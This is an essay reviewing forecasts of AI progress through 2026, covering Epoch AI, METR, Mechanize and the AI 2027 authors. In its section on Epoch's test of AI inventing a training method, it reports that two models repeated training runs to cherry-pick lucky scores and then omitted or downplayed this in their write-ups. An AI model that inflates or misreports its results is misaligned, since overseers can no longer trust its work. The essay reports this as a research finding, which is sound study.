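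Greenblatt found models especially good at replicating existing software. They write a set of tests and then revise the program until it passes, so they can usually recover from a bad decision along the way. Easily checked tasks therefore suit models both because companies can train on them and because models can check their own work during use.

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described a well-known example, the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The old version of Bun showed exactly how the new one should behave, much as the original program does in replication training. The June essay had listed porting among the few ordinary jobs that resemble its proposed exercises.

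These results support Mechanize's prediction about what AI would be able to do, and to some extent its explanation. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) looked for the cause of the sudden improvement in coding agents in late 2025. Sceptics had said that AI would first need some new ability, such as learning continually from experience, but Wiblin saw no progress on those supposed obstacles. The best explanation he could find was more training, including RL on coding tasks with checkable answers. That fits the claim that agents lacked data more than algorithms. Greenblatt had been sceptical of this view in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a response to people who expected performance to jump once companies had good RL environments.

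Laboratories don't publish full accounts of the tasks they train on, so it is unknown how much replication training contributed. The essay also predicted, more broadly, that varied practice would give models skills they could use almost anywhere, but there is little sign of this. Greenblatt thought that models' judgement did not transfer well between fields and was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. On a difficult AI research task where progress depended on choosing good ideas, Claude made as much progress as a human would in between a few days and a little over a week.

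Greenblatt also estimated roughly how much models' time horizons depend on the type of task. He put them at about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's test tasks, and two or three times shorter on a random sample of AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's. The same model might therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on typical internal ones. He still raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He took AI's success at the large projects as evidence that AI was more capable in general, and that RL worked better, than he had thought.

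The same difficulty is greater in messier jobs outside software. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who doubted that Mechanize's approach would work in non-technical jobs where success is hard to measure. In July 2026, Wiblin still counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions. He also cited METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks of the length a model completes half the time, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company that dismissed all its staff would have nobody to do the ones it always fails.

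Mechanize is trying to find ways to grade some of this messier work automatically. It tells recruits that writing code by hand is now too slow and that newcomers usually underestimate what AI agents can do. It advises them to take their first idea for a task and make it ten times harder. It looks for failures such as an agent making an important design decision without consulting the people it affects, or ignoring the conventions of an existing codebase. Engineers grade such behaviour by combining ordinary tests with a second AI that follows written criteria. The AI grader is more flexible than tests, but it can give different scores to the same work.

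### Epoch AI on measuring automation

Epoch AI's staff publish much of their commentary in *Gradient Updates*, the institute's weekly newsletter. Its posts express their authors' opinions, which the institute does not necessarily endorse. Erdil's essay on multi-decade timelines appeared there.

Since Erdil left Epoch, other contributors have continued to question what benchmarks can show. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says it is fundamentally flawed to forecast job automation mainly by building complex benchmarks. One of its examples is GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on realistic tasks from many occupations, which took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to make. Later that year, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index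 of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Tasks from one research institute are a small sample of the economy's work, but they are the kind that Erdil had complained were missing from METR's tests.

Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" proposed tracking the automation of AI research task by task rather than with a single score. The title refers to an American government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Repeating the exercise would show how the automated share changes and where people are still needed. The ratings are their own judgements, and they called the list a first attempt.

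The newsletter has also taken up the question of whether AI could cause a software-only intelligence explosion. Two contributors estimated the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, better AI produces still better AI at an increasing rate. Below 1, the loop eventually fizzles out, although AI may speed up research considerably before then. One of their estimates used OpenAI's growth since late 2022:

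r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The numerator is the growth rate of software efficiency, which tripled each year. The denominator is the growth rate of research effort, with a weight of 0.67 on computing power and 0.33 on staff. Computing power grew 3.7-fold a year and staff grew 2.3-fold. In a software-only explosion, computing power stays fixed and only staff can grow, so r falls to a third of its value, about 0.32. Their other estimates, which measured research effort by counting published papers, were mostly above 1 before this correction and below 1 after it.

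This calculation already assumes that computing power puts no ceiling on progress, so it is less favourable to an explosion than it may appear. It also affects how to interpret METR's later findings at Anthropic, because Cotra's rule of squaring the speedup assumed equal weights. If researchers' work has a weight of one third, the speedup has to be cubed, and the necessary uplift is 8x to 27x instead of 4x to 9x.

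The two contributors put little trust in their own numbers. Counts of papers on language models miss ideas from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that the transformer uses. They had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, and had to assume the rate was constant. The usual model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost instant progress, even though experiments take time to run. They called instead for laboratory experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, or testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford to run such experiments at the largest scale.

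### Can AI invent a training method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a more direct test of AI's research ability, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Owen and Bye asked models to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, run experiments and decide when to stop.

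Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, while Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. A more generous assessment put Sol at 35%, but the 15% figure accounts for how much its method slowed training. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A person would have to check every result from an AI researcher that does this, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

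Newer models did better but still fell short of SDPO, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself, it could not match the original result either. Evidently these models had trouble both finding a research idea and carrying one out.

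The test covers a single invention and sets a high bar. SDPO was successful enough to publish, and most ideas human researchers try are not, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have scored well below it. Owen and Bye noted that progress had been exceptionally fast and planned to repeat the test with other inventions. Their result counts against the idea that AI could run a research project alone in the autumn of 2026, but it is compatible with METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people can supply the ideas and catch the mistakes.

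## Whose predictions for 2025 held up?

In 2025 AI developed much as AI 2027 had described, but more slowly. The scenario's authors estimated that progress moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The Epoch and Mechanize researchers made few checkable predictions for 2025. Neither group had expected full automation that year.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June. The increase took six months instead of two or three, and they put the pace at 44%.

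They calculated an overall figure by averaging within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Taking the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure, even though it made their own forecast look worse, because they cared more about what AI could do than about how many chips it used.

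The scenario clearly overestimated progress on coding benchmarks. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source Python projects, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. Valuations were lower than predicted at first, but Lifland later judged that they had roughly caught up with the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026.

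The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's measurements rose at 66% of the pace on the graph the AI 2027 authors had published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The authors also thought that most of the scenario's descriptions had held up. In the scenario, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released that July, fits this description well. The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage over its competitors, giving it three to nine months, while the authors put the real lead at two months or less. The two authors were grading their own loosely worded predictions, which left them room to be generous, but they did point out that one of their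 successes had already been true when they published.

### From a pace to a date

Lifland and Kokotajlo turned the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. In AI 2027, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% speed, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

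This method assumes that the whole scenario moves at one pace. In 2025 people still did most AI research, whereas the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding that research up. The first part could happen nearly on time and the second not at all, or the reverse. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario, despite the slow start.

In July 2026 the authors noted that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70–90% in August. But they had also changed the set of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and estimated uplift separately for public and internal models. Dropping the missed SWE-bench prediction raised the average, but dropping the compute predictions, which were mostly on schedule, probably lowered it, so it is hard to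 tell how much of the increase came from faster progress.

### Why uplift scored so low

Uplift had by far the worst grade, at 17% of the predicted pace. One critic argued that this mattered more than the 65% average because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. The critic added that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for most of that average. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that uplift had grown about as they expected, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

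Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2x in April 2025 and expects 1.5x by the end of the year, but it actually starts at 1.05x and reaches 1.25x. Uplift has grown by 0.2 instead of 0.3, which is not a bad forecast. Measured from the forecaster's mistaken starting point, though, it has grown by only 0.05, or 17% of the expected pace. That figure also overstates the delay, because the gain above 1x is half what the forecaster expected. It is therefore one doubling behind, or five months if it doubles as fast as Kokotajlo later estimated.

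A trial by METR gives good reason to lower the starting estimate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

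The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. They believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the actual uplift was about 0.84. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

These were large, mature projects with strict standards, and the developers knew them very well, which left AI less room to help. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial doesn't measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which is what AI 2027 was forecasting. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up, which makes the anecdotes that forecasters had to rely on in early 2025 less reliable as evidence.

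METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less (METR 2026), or uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

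Because of these problems, METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It has also returned to self-reports, with a survey that asked 349 technical workers separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work (METR, 2026). The two can differ if, for example, someone uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour but doesn't need one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording.

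The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time that developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people answered 10x or more to at least two questions about value. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

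### What 421 forecasters expected

Like the AI 2027 authors, 421 other people made forecasts for 2025 that can be checked. Early that year, they answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and Epoch AI later analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. As a group, the respondents were therefore much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people.

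| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 72% with OpenAI's o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
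| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as AI 2027 had. They underestimated Cybench scores, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

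Respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Of the ranges that respondents were 80% sure would contain the answer, 87% did for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% did for revenue. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

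Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Most of that group still expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who share Erdil's view. Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, might have counted as part of the later group.

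### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the dispute

Lifland and Erdil disagree less about future scores than about what those scores mean, so the table doesn't show which of them is right. If both give the same probability to a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, that score is no reason to favour either of them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro actually averaged 1.13 on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, slightly above the human experts' baseline. Lifland sees that as a step towards automated research, with a list of gaps still to close. Erdil can object, as he did to METR's tasks, that real research is much messier.

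Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett appear to have published almost no numerical forecasts for the end of 2025. Their most concrete prediction from that year was that reinforcement learning would produce AI able to complete very complex software projects from precise specifications, and this largely came true in 2026. Besiroglu's test, whether OpenAI would reach $500 billion in revenue, had no deadline.

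One year without AGI also adds little support for a forecast that puts full automation decades away. Suppose one forecaster's median for AGI is 20 years away and another's is six, and each assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI until it arrives. The first forecaster then gives a 97% chance of no AGI in the first year, and the second gives 89%. If the year passes without AGI, the odds in favour of the longer forecast rise by a factor of only 1.08. Real forecasters who expect AGI in six years give it less than an 11% chance of arriving in the first year, so the true factor is smaller.

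Some observers have concluded that the two views lead to much the same predictions until AI is about as capable as people. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear sooner, but worries that people will miss it unless someone runs informative experiments. Uplift would be a good thing to measure, because the two sides should expect different values well before AGI arrives.

### Impressive models and useful models

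In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) thought each side was partly right, because models were becoming impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predicted but were becoming useful at the slower rate expected by people with long timelines. Despite his investment in Mechanize, he was sceptical of the kind of training it sells. He argued that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies wouldn't need to pay to have models trained specifically to use a web browser or Excel.

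One of Patel's examples came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that people are valuable because nobody has to build a new training process for each small task in each laboratory. Jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, many of them specific to one workplace, and he expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn them on the job as well as people do.

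Patel also rejected the idea that businesses were just slow to adopt AI. He argued that a model as capable as a skilled worker would be easier to take on than a new employee because it could read a company's files in minutes. As evidence that models weren't that capable, he said revenue was four orders of magnitude below what it would be if they were. Comparing $30 billion in revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn gives a gap closer to three orders of magnitude, which is still very large.

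Revenue is also the best evidence against Patel's verdict. Epoch AI noted that it grew faster than even the survey's optimistic respondents expected, which suggests models were becoming useful faster than either side had predicted. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were already on track in July 2026 to reach a combined annual rate of more than $200 billion by the end of that year. But customers can spend that much on help with parts of jobs, so the figure doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs.

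80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence twice. In his first review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) explained why many people had moved their forecasts later during 2025. Training on mathematics and code had not made models good at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which was expensive and hard to repeat. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for AGI had moved from July 2031 to November 2033. He still thought AI had improved steadily all year, while opinion about it had swung back and forth.

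Wiblin recorded that review on January 29, 2026, and opinion had reversed before he published it. In a February update, 80,000 Hours suggested that models had simply become good enough to be worth using at work, and that progress might not have sped up. Small improvements can make models useful for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, but at 99.5% per step it will succeed 78% of the time. This would explain how models could look impressive throughout 2025 and seem to become useful all at once at the end of the year.

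By July Wiblin had shortened his timelines by about a year. He withdrew much of his argument about cost, because Redwood Research had found that AI cost about 3% as much as a person for the tasks it completed, even as those tasks got longer. The main evidence against shorter timelines was how badly AI ran real businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin thought AI was getting better at this sort of work, but he knew of no test that could show whether it was catching up with AI's progress in coding or falling further behind.
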